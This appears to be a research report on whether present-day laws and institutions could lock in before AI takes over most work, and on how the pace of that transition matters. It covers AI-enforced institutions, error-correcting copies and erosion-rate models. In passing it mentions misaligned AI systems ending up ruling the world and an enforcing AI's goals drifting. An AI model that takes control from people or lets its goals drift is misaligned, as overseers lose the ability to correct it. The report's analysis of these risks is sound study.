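# How the pace of the transition to advanced AI affects whether present-day actions lock in

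## What does it mean for a decision to lock in, and for a transition to be gradual or sudden?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems today do a limited share of the work that keeps economies and governments running. Many researchers expect that share to grow until AI systems do most of it. In this report, "the handover" means that later stage, and "the transition" means the period leading up to it, starting from limited use like today's. Some writers also claim that the values, laws and institutions people have built into AI systems by the handover could be very hard to change afterwards. If they are right, a law that a parliament passes in the 2020s might matter for a very long time, provided that it survives until the handover and somebody then builds it into the AI systems.

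Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned how safe that proviso is in a 2020 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He reasoned that in a world where AI systems can do everything people do, people will to some extent put their values and the design of their institutions into software, and step back from running things themselves. Code might then be more stable than traditional institutions. This argument concerns what people do close to the handover. Garfinkel was "a lot more unsure" how much it implies about whether the things people do today will lock in if the process is gradual or takes a really long time. He was not very sure of the earlier steps either, because he doubted that many important things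 could go one way or the other and then stay fixed for a very long period.

Nobody can answer his question without first settling what counts as locking in, and what exactly is supposed to be gradual.

### When has something locked in?

In everyday use, a locked-in decision is one that nobody can reverse. The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in similarly in *The Precipice* (2020), as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss this definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They decline to use it because "impossible" has to mean impossible for somebody. Suppose a government builds AI officials that could rewrite its constitution but will never choose to. Whether the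 constitution is impossible to change then depends on whether the officials' unused power counts as an option, and there is no obvious way to decide.

They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the future locks in at some moment if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. Suppose four voting systems each have a one-in-four chance of becoming the world's standard, and after some treaty one of them has a 95 per cent chance. Something locked in with the treaty, even if that system takes another century to spread. Finnveden and his co-authors mean the odds that a hyper-informed observer would give, one who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still has to treat the weather as random. An ordinary person's uncertainty can fall without anything locking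 in, as when a historian finds an old document.

In this report, lock-in means a large and lasting reduction in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. It can happen gradually, with no clear date. For example, a ruling group might first secure its position for a few decades, then use those decades to secure it for a few centuries.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that no one can leave, whereas in some of the cases he cares about most, powerful people could change course at any time but won't. It also suggests a state that stays the same, though a society might lock in to an endless cycle of boom and bust. And since no one can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction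 is "significant", there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and milder forms of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", for which he sets three conditions: the effect could easily not have occurred, it lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of the time that civilisation lasts, and it changes how good one should expect the future to be in a predictable direction.

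The duration requirement for lock-in is strict. A law that lasts 300 years falls far short of it if civilisation lasts a million years. A decision made today must first meet the easier requirement that its effect lasts until the handover.

The requirement that things could have gone otherwise is easier to overlook, because people tend to infer it from the fact that something lasted. Persistence is how long an action's effect lasts. Contingency is how much the outcome would have differed without the action. Suppose a regulator in 2026 orders the makers of AI diagnostic tools to keep a log of every error, and in 2076 every maker still keeps one. The practice has persisted for fifty years, but if insurers would have insisted on the same logs by 2030 anyway, the order made a difference for only four of those years.

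Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, but they do not claim that the future is very contingent. Perhaps most people, given long enough to think, would reach fairly similar views about what is good to do. In that case, the future could be extremely stable even though today's disputes had little effect on it.

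That leaves predictability, since an action can have huge, lasting, contingent effects that nobody could have aimed at. Leverage is the ability to make a lasting difference in a direction one can foresee, and Garfinkel gave Lempel and colleagues some historical reasons to think it is scarce, even over technologies that changed almost everything about later life. Someone in 1750 who somehow knew that industrialisation was coming and would matter enormously would still have had next to no leverage over it. To make the year 2000 better, they might have backed the country they most wanted to see in the lead, but England's dominance had already faded a good deal 200 years later, and the institutions of the time may have been too hard for any one person or organisation to change. Someone in 10,000 BC, at the start of farming, would have had even less leverage. An ancient Greek who noticed that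 certain eels give electric shocks had, in all likelihood, no way to influence electrification in the nineteenth century.

### Soon is not the same as sudden

Garfinkel asks about two different possibilities, that the process might be gradual or that it might take a long time to get there. People often confuse these with a third, that AI capability might increase suddenly.

The arrival date is the calendar date of the handover. The pace is how long the transition takes, counted from when AI systems' share of the work starts to climb well above its present level. That starting point could be now or decades away. Some invented dates show how the arrival date and the pace can vary independently.

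| Case | AI's share of work starts to climb | Handover | Length of transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and quick | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| Soon and slow | 2026 | 2056 | 30 years |
| Late and quick | 2093 | 2096 | 3 years |
| Late and slow | 2056 | 2096 | 40 years |

In the soon-and-slow case, "soon" has to include fairly distant dates, because the time until the handover consists of the wait before the climb starts plus the climb itself. The transition therefore can't be longer than the time left until the handover. A handover in 2031 rules out a gradual transition, while one in 2096 is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden one. Good evidence that the handover is near is also evidence that the transition will be short, but evidence that it is far off is of very little use in predicting the pace, so it would be a mistake to treat "late" and "gradual" as one scenario.

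In both late cases, a rule written in 2026 has to survive seventy years. In the quick case, AI does a limited share of the work for sixty-seven of those years, and then nearly everything changes within three. In the slow case, thirty fairly ordinary years are followed by forty of continual change. It is not obvious which case gives the rule a better chance of surviving, and this uncertainty is the part of Garfinkel's doubt that concerns pace alone.

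A jump, by contrast, is a break in the trend of AI capability. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives a usable way to measure one. The size of a jump is how far the new advance lands above the extended past trend, counted in years of progress at the past rate. If the best score on some test has been rising by two points a year and a new system adds twenty at once, that is a jump of about ten years. AI Impacts had seen no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely around AGI than for technologies in general, where the rate is very low, but it treats the question as open.

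A transition can be sudden even if progress is continuous. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Everest, where each millimetre is barely higher than the last but you still would not want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would need roughly three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The estimate depends on the model's inputs, but it illustrates how such a change could happen within one presidential term without any break in the trend.

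### Being able to do the work, and doing it

Davidson's percentages describe what AI could do. A jump in a laboratory might be followed by decades in which firms and ministries carry on much as before. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, has its own speed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three stages: a system with some capability exists, people build it into widely used products and workflows, and measurable effects on society begin. Their standard example of a lag is electricity in American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. (Language models drafted most of this report for the RAND Corporation,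 and its human authors checked it.)

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also cite that 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly a question's wording affects the answers, so it is poor evidence of how long the lag in diffusion will be. Nor do they think the electrical precedent must hold, because software spreads through networks that already exist, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

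Even steady growth in use can look abrupt from outside. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. For example, if the AI part starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year, AI still accounts for only about a tenth of output after seven years. A little over three years later, it accounts for half. Both growth rates stay constant throughout, yet most people would probably date the change to the last few years.

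All of this concerns economic work. Garfinkel spoke of people stepping back from economic *or* political processes, and he listed law enforcement and arbitration among the things AI might partly take over. One change could happen without the other. Offices and warehouses could run on AI while human legislators, judges and voters still debate the rules and can repeal those they dislike. A state could also hand surveillance and policing to AI while most of its citizens still had jobs. The two are connected, since Garfinkel worried that people whose labour has little value may also lose political representation. The handover, as defined above, requires both changes, but the political one probably matters more to whether a law or an institution locks in, because people amend and enforce laws through political processes.

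### Older words for speed

Most writing on this subject uses the word "takeoff", which has had several meanings. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three speeds. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measures the time from when machines reach human-level intelligence to when they reach superintelligence. He doesn't measure how long AI takes to spread through society, so a fast takeoff in his sense could come at the end of a forty-year transition.

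Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote that takeoff speed is the rate at which AI systems' intelligence changes, not the rate at which people see the world change. He even argued that a takeoff over hours or days would disrupt society less than a slower one, because more intelligent systems would act with more care. That holds only if the designers got the systems' goals right beforehand, which he assumed.

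In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) measured the speed of takeoff by growth in world output. He contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration, which he thought more likely. He called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent doubling takes about twenty-three years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history, and it has little in common with Bostrom's slow takeoff.

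The word "slow" did confuse readers. Another LessWrong post, *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, reports that its writer had long taken "slow" to mean more calendar years, when people were using it to mean "smooth". The post adds that a smooth takeoff may well be faster, because AI that is already useful helps produce more AI.

From here on, a transition is "sudden" if AI systems go from doing a limited share of economic and political work to doing most of it within a few years, and "gradual" if that takes several decades. A transition of ten or fifteen years falls in between. Both terms refer only to pace, regardless of when the transition ends or whether capability jumps along the way.

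## Why could handing work to AI make decisions permanent?

Garfinkel's 2020 argument depends on what an institution consists of. A tax office today is mostly people applying rules, and those people are replaced every few decades. Their replacements learn the rules imperfectly, and some will want to change them. If software assesses the returns and settles the disputes instead, the office goes on applying the same rules until someone alters the code. This supports Garfinkel's suggestion, but software might also be less stable than traditional institutions, since one administrator can rewrite a program overnight, whereas millions of people may need years to unlearn a custom. Software makes a decision permanent only if those who could rewrite it never do. Several writers have tried to explain how that could happen.

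### What has kept societies changing

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies exactly as they were, but none succeeded. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky (2021) asked what stopped them and whether it would still stop anyone after AI had greatly accelerated science and technology.

Death is one obstacle to making decisions permanent. A ruler can pass power to a child or an ally, but a lot changes at each succession, and over a long period there are many. AI systems don't age, and better medicine might stop people from ageing too. It isn't clear how much difference this would make. In their Forethought report on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They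 also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power in some other way before they would die of old age.

Karnofsky treats the replacement of generations as a separate source of change, because a population's values can change even when its rulers stay the same. He imagines a society of "digital people", minds that run as software, which fills all its available space and then has no births or deaths to change who is in it. Turnover could also partly stop without digital people. Once AI systems do most official work, retirements no longer bring in new officials, although voters still grow old and their children may still disagree with them.

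Governments have also never been able to see or control everything in their territory. AI surveillance would help them do both, and automated armed forces might protect them from coups. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that rebels win either because soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or because they can defeat the forces that stay loyal. A regime whose soldiers are reliably loyal AI systems doesn't face mutiny, and with enough of them it could also defeat an open revolt. In 2022 it cost about ten dollars an hour to rent chips that could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. A round-the-clock AI watcher for each citizen would therefore have cost nearly $88,000 a year, even if software as capable as a human watcher had existed. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade.

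Droughts, epidemics and eruptions have upended societies as well. AI systems don't catch diseases or depend on harvests. With nuclear power or a few years of stored energy, they could keep running even if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun.

New technology is a harder source of change to stop. Inventions affect which values flourish. Farming, for example, brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and his co-authors expect this source of change to end at technological maturity, when nothing major remains to invent. Until then, however, AI would probably speed it up. A group that already had overwhelming power and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted might be able to stay in power through the upheavals, but no group is in that position today.

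Democratic governments also change things on purpose, to improve people's lives. Karnofsky expects the room for improvement to shrink eventually, and some governments may then prefer to lock in the way things are.

The remaining factor is competition from outside. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the war. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a time, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Karnofsky thinks technology is least likely to remove this factor, since governments with very advanced AI could still attack or threaten one another.

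### An institution that AI systems enforce

Even if all these causes of change disappeared, somebody would still need a way to hold a particular rule in place. Finnveden and his co-authors describe how a sufficiently powerful group could do this, but say much less about whether any group would choose to. Suppose the world's main powers agree, some time after AGI is invented, to permanently ban engineered plagues.

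The drafters must first specify what the ban covers. No written treaty can anticipate every case, and two centuries later nobody can ask the drafters whether some new kind of vaccine research breaks it. An AI system could preserve far more detail than a treaty. Before the ban took effect, it could question the drafters at length about borderline cases and store enough information about them to predict their views on cases they never considered.

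The powers then have to align an AI system with the ban, which means building one that competently pursues the ban's purpose and never deliberately works against it. Nobody had a general solution when the report came out in 2023, and the report acknowledges arguments that the problem could be very difficult. It considers the problem easier for a dominant group, however, partly because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. The group could also forbid rival systems, which would allow it to use slow and expensive methods, such as studying the internal workings of a single system at great length. Small misreadings of the ban would not matter much, as long as the system stopped every serious attempt to make a plague. The report considers this easier version likely to be solvable, given enough time and investment. If nobody solves it, the report considers it more likely that misaligned AI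 systems would end up ruling the world than that politics would carry on as usual.

The system must also be able to enforce the ban, because people could ignore an AI that only gives advice. MacAskill's 2025 Forethought essay restates the whole argument and gives two options for enforcement. The AI could run the government itself, or the powers could design every military and police system to obey the rules, refer unclear cases to the central AI, and stop anyone from building forces that do not obey.

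Once the system works, the group stores copies of it around the world. If a fire or an earthquake destroys one copy, the operators replace it from another.

An AI system that enforces a ban for centuries will have to learn about new laboratories and new biology, and this learning might gradually change its goals. The operators therefore keep an unaltered copy of the original system. For each hard case, they start a fresh copy of the original, tell it only what it needs to know, and compare its verdict with the working system's decision. MacAskill likens this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. The verdict might depend on how the case was summarised, so Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting many copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and having them discuss the answer.

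Some questions might still produce endless disagreement. A sufficiently cautious institution could respond by choosing a safe, second-best option and keeping its AI systems away from the argument that caused the disagreement. It could even ban philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar cases arose. These measures would sacrifice a lot, and Finnveden and his co-authors hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy. They mention them to show how far an institution could go if it valued stability above all else.

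An institution of this kind could leave some things open to change. For example, the same methods could prevent anything except a popular vote from changing a constitution.

### What the copies protect against

Hardware faults are rare, and voting among copies makes them far less dangerous. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its rules, and each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of developing an error each year. At the end of the year, the operators compare all three and restore any damaged copy from the majority. The institution loses its rules only if at least two copies develop errors in the same year. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.000297, and the chance that all three do is 0.01³, or 0.000001, which gives a total of about 0.03 per cent.

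More copies reduce the risk very quickly.

| Copies | Chance per year that a majority goes wrong | Average wait until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2.9 million years |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk about thirtyfold. Engineers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and his co-authors cite results going back to the mathematician John von Neumann, which imply that a protected computation of *w* steps needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even when *w* is huge.

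The yearly comparison is essential. If nobody checked the copies for a century, each would have a 63 per cent chance of containing an error, and with three copies the majority would probably be wrong.

The assumption that copies fail independently is even bigger. Suppose that once in a thousand years, on average, a single event corrupts every copy. It might be a faulty update that the operators install everywhere, or sabotage by someone with access to all the sites. The institution will then lose its rules about that often, whether it keeps seven copies or seven hundred. Finnveden and his co-authors consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disruptions, such as a meteor that hits a computer and damages everything in it. Spreading the copies across the world protects against local accidents but not against a global catastrophe or intelligent opponents,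 so their argument also requires an institution strong enough to defend itself.

Error correction also doesn't fix a bad specification. If the drafters of the plague ban wrote a definition that left out fungi, every copy would preserve the omission. A system's aims can also drift while its hardware works correctly. The AI might accurately process what it reads about some new form of artificial life and, as a result, change its idea of what counts as a plague. Keeping an original to consult is meant to catch such drift, but a fresh copy of the original would also have to learn about artificial life before it could judge the case.

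Finnveden and his co-authors regard the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption as solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift because, although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they can't rule out every possible source of change. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years and is willing to stagnate.

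### Rulers, successors and territory

Values could also persist without an AI-enforced constitution. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him very closely. Stalin could then have lived on indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Rulers who did die could design their successors. Most of the minds people create in future will probably be AI systems, whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then design a population to support him and would not need to spy on it. Values could also become permanent without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and others with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society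 that gave every new mind the morals of the day might unintentionally end that progress.

People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence, and social pressure might lead less extreme people to make some of their convictions unshakeable. MacAskill worries about this mainly when those people will hold power for a very long time.

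MacAskill's remaining mechanisms involve competition between powers. If a single dictator or a small group controlled the whole world, competition between countries would no longer force change. The dictator might still step down or have a change of heart, so MacAskill doesn't treat even a global dictatorship as certain to lock in one particular future. But he thinks serious reflection is less likely when a ruler never has to listen to opposing arguments. A world with many powers could also stop changing if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found an answer, but he thinks advanced technology could make the advantage last, especially between star systems, so that whoever claimed or bought the stars first could keep them.

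MacAskill argues that space settlement could come surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would supply enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking control from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If it falls by a third, the standard deviation, which expresses the same spread in the original units, falls by only about 18 per cent. On his estimate, most of today's uncertainty about how good the future will be would remain in 2100.

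The estimate is his personal judgement rather than a calculation from the separate mechanisms. It relies on AGI being likely this century, and he supports this with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which put the chance at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. The estimate also covers the whole century, so a treaty signed in 2070 could account for much of the fall even if nothing people did in the 2020s made any difference.

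### Would competition keep things changing?

The economist Robin Hanson is much more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he responds to the version of the argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, objecting that immortality is nowhere near enough to produce either stable values or control of the world. He notes that people until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but its values often change too, and it "consistently rots".

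The software example only partly supports his argument. A program from 1995 may fail today because the machines and programs around it have changed, even though the original file is identical, bit for bit. The AI-enforced institution relies on this kind of preservation, since its operators use an unaltered original to check the altered successors. But the old program does fail, and an original mind revived in an unrecognisable world might likewise give useless verdicts.

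Hanson's more serious objection is that a permanent set of values requires some power to keep its values stable, take over the world, and then impose those values everywhere for good. The only scenario in MacAskill's book that seemed to him even remotely capable of producing this was from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than the whole of humanity. Hanson has long been sceptical of that scenario. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and his co-authors also think aliens are what would most likely disrupt a locked-in civilisation.

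In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. He thinks a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each stop this competitive pressure in principle, but that it is hard to see what would stop it without any of them.

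In reply to an earlier criticism from Hanson's blog, Karnofsky had already given reasons similar to Assadi's for thinking that military competition might end. The first country or company to develop very advanced AI might gain a large enough lead to dominate the rest. The major powers might foresee that danger and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky said he was far from confident in his thinking on the subject.

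Karnofsky also describes three kinds of long-run future. Under "full discretionary lock-in", governments face no serious threats and can fix whatever features of society they choose. Under "predictable competitive dynamics", military rivalry continues but has a foreseeable result, a galaxy populated mainly by the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings. Karnofsky thinks Hanson's own picture implies something like this, because in it the population grows until nearly everyone must work all the time to survive. Under "true dynamism", the future stays open, perhaps because people took deliberate steps to prevent the other two outcomes. Karnofsky argues that if events this century determine which kind of future follows, this may be the most important century there will ever be, even if the result is true dynamism.

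That answers a critic who thinks competition would make this century unimportant, but it offers much less to somebody who wants a particular law to last. A competitive future might be permanent even if no legislation had shaped it. If selection determines which values survive, a law from 2026 that guarantees workers a day of rest will probably lose its effect eventually, even if it was still in force at the handover. Today's rules matter to the long run mainly in futures where somebody is free to keep them.

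Hanson does not expect values to keep changing forever. He thinks competition may eventually make them converge, and guesses that this would happen a lot faster if people gave central organisations the power to regulate competition. He therefore sees such regulation as a possible cause of bad lock-in, whereas MacAskill's book favours it as a protection against bad lock-in.

### The years before the handover

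Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time. A society that avoids it can change its mind later, but a few years under a government that wants it could fix decisions indefinitely. If the chance of such a government succeeding were 1 per cent per decade, the chance of it happening at some point in a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. But the later lock-in happens, the more likely today's laws are to have disappeared by then, and only what is in place at that point would be locked in.

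In the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) said that truly irreversible decisions about AI were probably not coming "anytime soon", even if progress was quite rapid. He granted that the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War had lasting effects, but he thought such cases were rare, a view he also held in 2020. AI has advanced a great deal since the talk. MacAskill, writing seven years later, thought it likely that a group could already start to entrench itself in stages, although the technology that would make the result permanent still lay in the future.

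An AI-enforced institution needs AGI, and Finnveden and his co-authors don't claim that it would be feasible as soon as AGI exists, because sufficiently stable systems could take longer to develop. They also say that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough, so parts of the mechanism could start to work during the transition. In either case, the institution preserves only what somebody puts into it. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values of the American founders, which have survived in modified form for some two and a half centuries, could end up in AI-enforced institutions and last for an extremely long time. If so, they will have survived until then without help from AI. If a parliament passes a law in 2026 and repeals it in 2040, an institution that AI systems begin to enforce in 2050 won't preserve that law.

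## How likely is a decision made today to last until the handover?

A small yearly risk becomes a large one over decades. Suppose that each year there is a 3 per cent chance that a parliament repeals a certain law or that events make it irrelevant. The law then has an 86 per cent chance of lasting five years, but only a 30 per cent chance of lasting forty. This yearly risk is the law's erosion rate, the chance per unit of time that something undoes an action's effect or makes it irrelevant.

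On those figures, the law is far more likely to survive a five-year transition than a forty-year one. But a five-year transition would fit the same upheaval into an eighth of the time, which might push the yearly risk above 3 per cent. Whether a faster transition makes the law more likely to last depends on how much it raises that risk.

### A formula for survival

The following formula is an illustration built for this report. Nobody has fitted it to data. It only shows which assumptions favour which pace.

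Total erosion is the sum of the yearly rates. A rate of 0.03 for forty years gives a total of 1.2. The total can exceed 1 because it is the average number of fatal blows the law would suffer if somebody reinstated it after each one. If the blows fall independently, the chance *S* that the law suffers none is

*S* = exp(−total erosion),

where exp(−*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. For a total of 1.2, *S* is 0.30.

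Now let *G* be the amount of social change that the transition brings, and let that change arrive evenly over *T* years, so that society changes at a speed of *G*/*T*. Let the erosion rate be *k*(*G*/*T*)^*p*. The constant *k* sets how fragile the law is in general, and *p* sets how strongly the rate responds to speed. If society changes twice as fast, the rate stays the same when *p* is 0, doubles when *p* is 1, and quadruples when *p* is 2. Multiplying the rate by the number of years gives

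total erosion = *k* *G*^*p* *T*^(1−*p*).

The table sets *G* to 1 and compares a transition of five years with one of forty.

| How the erosion rate responds to speed | Yearly rate, 5 years | Yearly rate, 40 years | *S*, 5 years | *S*, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*p* = 0, *k* = 0.03) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| In proportion (*p* = 1, *k* = 0.6) | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
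| More than in proportion (*p* = 2, *k* = 2) | 0.08 | 0.00125 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

When *p* is 0, the number of threats to the law depends on how many years pass. Elections happen every four or five years and officials retire in their sixties, however quickly offices adopt AI. A forty-year transition contains eight times as many of these threats as the sudden one, so the law is more likely to last through the sudden transition.

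When *p* is 1, each step of the transition carries a fixed risk, whenever it happens. For example, a privacy law might have to survive the automation of the tax office, then of the police, then of the courts, and each step might give ministers a reason to repeal it. The law faces the same steps whether the transition takes five years or forty, so the pace doesn't affect its chance of surviving.

When *p* is 2, changes erode a decision more if they happen at the same time. A parliament that deals with one upheaval at a time might amend a law and keep its purpose, but it might scrap the law if it faces several at once. In the table, the five-year transition has sixty-four times the yearly erosion rate of the forty-year one and lasts an eighth as long, so its total erosion is eight times as high.

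The constants are arbitrary, so it means nothing that 0.95 in the bottom row is larger than 0.86 in the top one. If *k* were 10 instead of 2, the bottom row would be 0.14 and 0.78. Within a row, though, the direction of the difference depends only on *p*. A sudden transition preserves more than a gradual one if *p* is below 1, and less if *p* is above 1. *p* can also be a fraction. At 0.5, a transition that lasts eight times as long has 2.8 times the total erosion. There is some historical evidence about real erosion rates, but anyone who still doesn't know which row applies has to average over the rows, and that average also depends on the constants.

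### What the table leaves out

The table measures time from the start of the transition. That favours the sudden case, because a shorter transition then brings an earlier handover. The handover could instead come seventy years from now in both cases, after a transition of either three years or forty. If the erosion rate is 0.03 throughout, including the years before the transition starts, the law then has a 12 per cent chance of surviving in both cases, so the sudden transition's advantage in the top row comes entirely from its earlier handover.

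Pace can still matter when the handover date is fixed, provided the transition itself adds danger. Suppose ordinary politics erodes the law at a rate of 0.01 a year for all seventy years, and each year of the transition adds another 0.02 regardless of speed. The law then has a 47 per cent chance of surviving if the transition takes three years and a 22 per cent chance if it takes forty. If the transition's extra erosion follows the bottom row instead, the chances are 25 per cent for the three-year transition and 47 per cent for the forty-year one.

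Change might also arrive unevenly. If half of the change in a forty-year transition comes in the last five years, a decision's chance of surviving falls from 0.95 to 0.89 in the bottom row and stays the same in the top two. A long transition can therefore have some of the destructive effect of a sudden one.

The table also assumes the same amount of change in both transitions, but the gradual one's forty years leave more time for wars, migrations and inventions that have little to do with AI. If the gradual transition brought twice as much change, a decision's chance of surviving it would stay at 0.30 in the top row, fall from 0.55 to 0.30 in the middle row, and fall from 0.95 to 0.82 in the bottom row. The middle row would then favour a sudden transition as well.

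### Erosion at a constant rate

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney used a similar model to ask whether people can predictably improve the very distant future. In his model, outside events cancel an action's effect at a constant rate *r*, so the effect survives for *t* years with probability exp(−*rt*). The table's top row also assumes a constant rate.

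An action stops making a difference when some event either destroys what it achieved or would have brought about the same result had nobody acted. Either event ends the action's effect, so the two rates add up. Suppose a law has a repeal rate of 0.02 a year, and that without it, another parliament would have passed the same law at a rate of 0.03 a year. After forty years, there is a 45 per cent chance that nobody has repealed the law, but only a 14 per cent chance that it still makes a difference, because its effect ends at the combined rate of 0.05 a year.

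Tarsney used the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. He assumed that public health work in developing countries would produce 10,000 years of healthy life, and that work against catastrophes that could end civilisation would raise civilisation's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. If people eventually settle other star systems, the catastrophe work does more good in expectation as long as *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or roughly one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, *r* has to be below about 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years.

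These thresholds depend heavily on his other assumptions, most of which he chose to make the second option look bad. Suppose the $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a year of future civilisation is worth a hundred times as much as a year of today's. The threshold on Earth then rises to 0.006, or one event about every 170 years.

But *r* matters most. In part of its range, cutting it tenfold raises the value of the second option about ten-thousandfold, because the effect lasts longer and reaches many more stars, so even a slim chance that *r* is very low can decide the comparison. Tarsney gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to an *r* of one in a million or less. That scenario alone makes the second option worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. He worries that the argument is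 then "Pascalian", meaning that it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

His thresholds can't be used to judge whether a law from 2026 will survive until the handover, because his example starts a thousand years from now and so leaves out the transition, unless the transition comes extraordinarily late. He also suspects that *r* is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, since such reforms are easier to undo, or to achieve later if nobody achieves them now. At a rate of 0.000135 a year, even forty years would reduce an action's chance of surviving by only about half a per cent. Pace therefore hardly matters at rates that low, though it matters a lot at 0.03 a year.

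*r* may also not be constant in a world where AI systems can enforce decisions. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles somewhere. If he is right, the erosion rate could be high until the handover and very low afterwards. The expected long-run value of an action would then be roughly its chance of reaching the handover multiplied by its value if it does. Raising that chance from 0.30 to 0.86 increases the expected value less than threefold, far less than the effect of *r* in Tarsney's model. The difference is larger for more fragile actions. At an erosion rate of 0.10 a year, 61 per cent survive five years and under 2 per cent survive forty, a ratio of about thirty-three.

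Tarsney points out that when an effect's erosion rate is unknown, the longer the effect has lasted, the more likely it is that the rate is low. If half of a country's new laws erode at 0.01 a year and half at 0.10, about 97 per cent of the laws that survive forty years will come from the slower-eroding half. When nobody can tell the two kinds apart, a law that has lasted since 1986 is therefore more likely to reach the handover than an equally well-drafted law from 2026.

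### Choices that reinforce themselves

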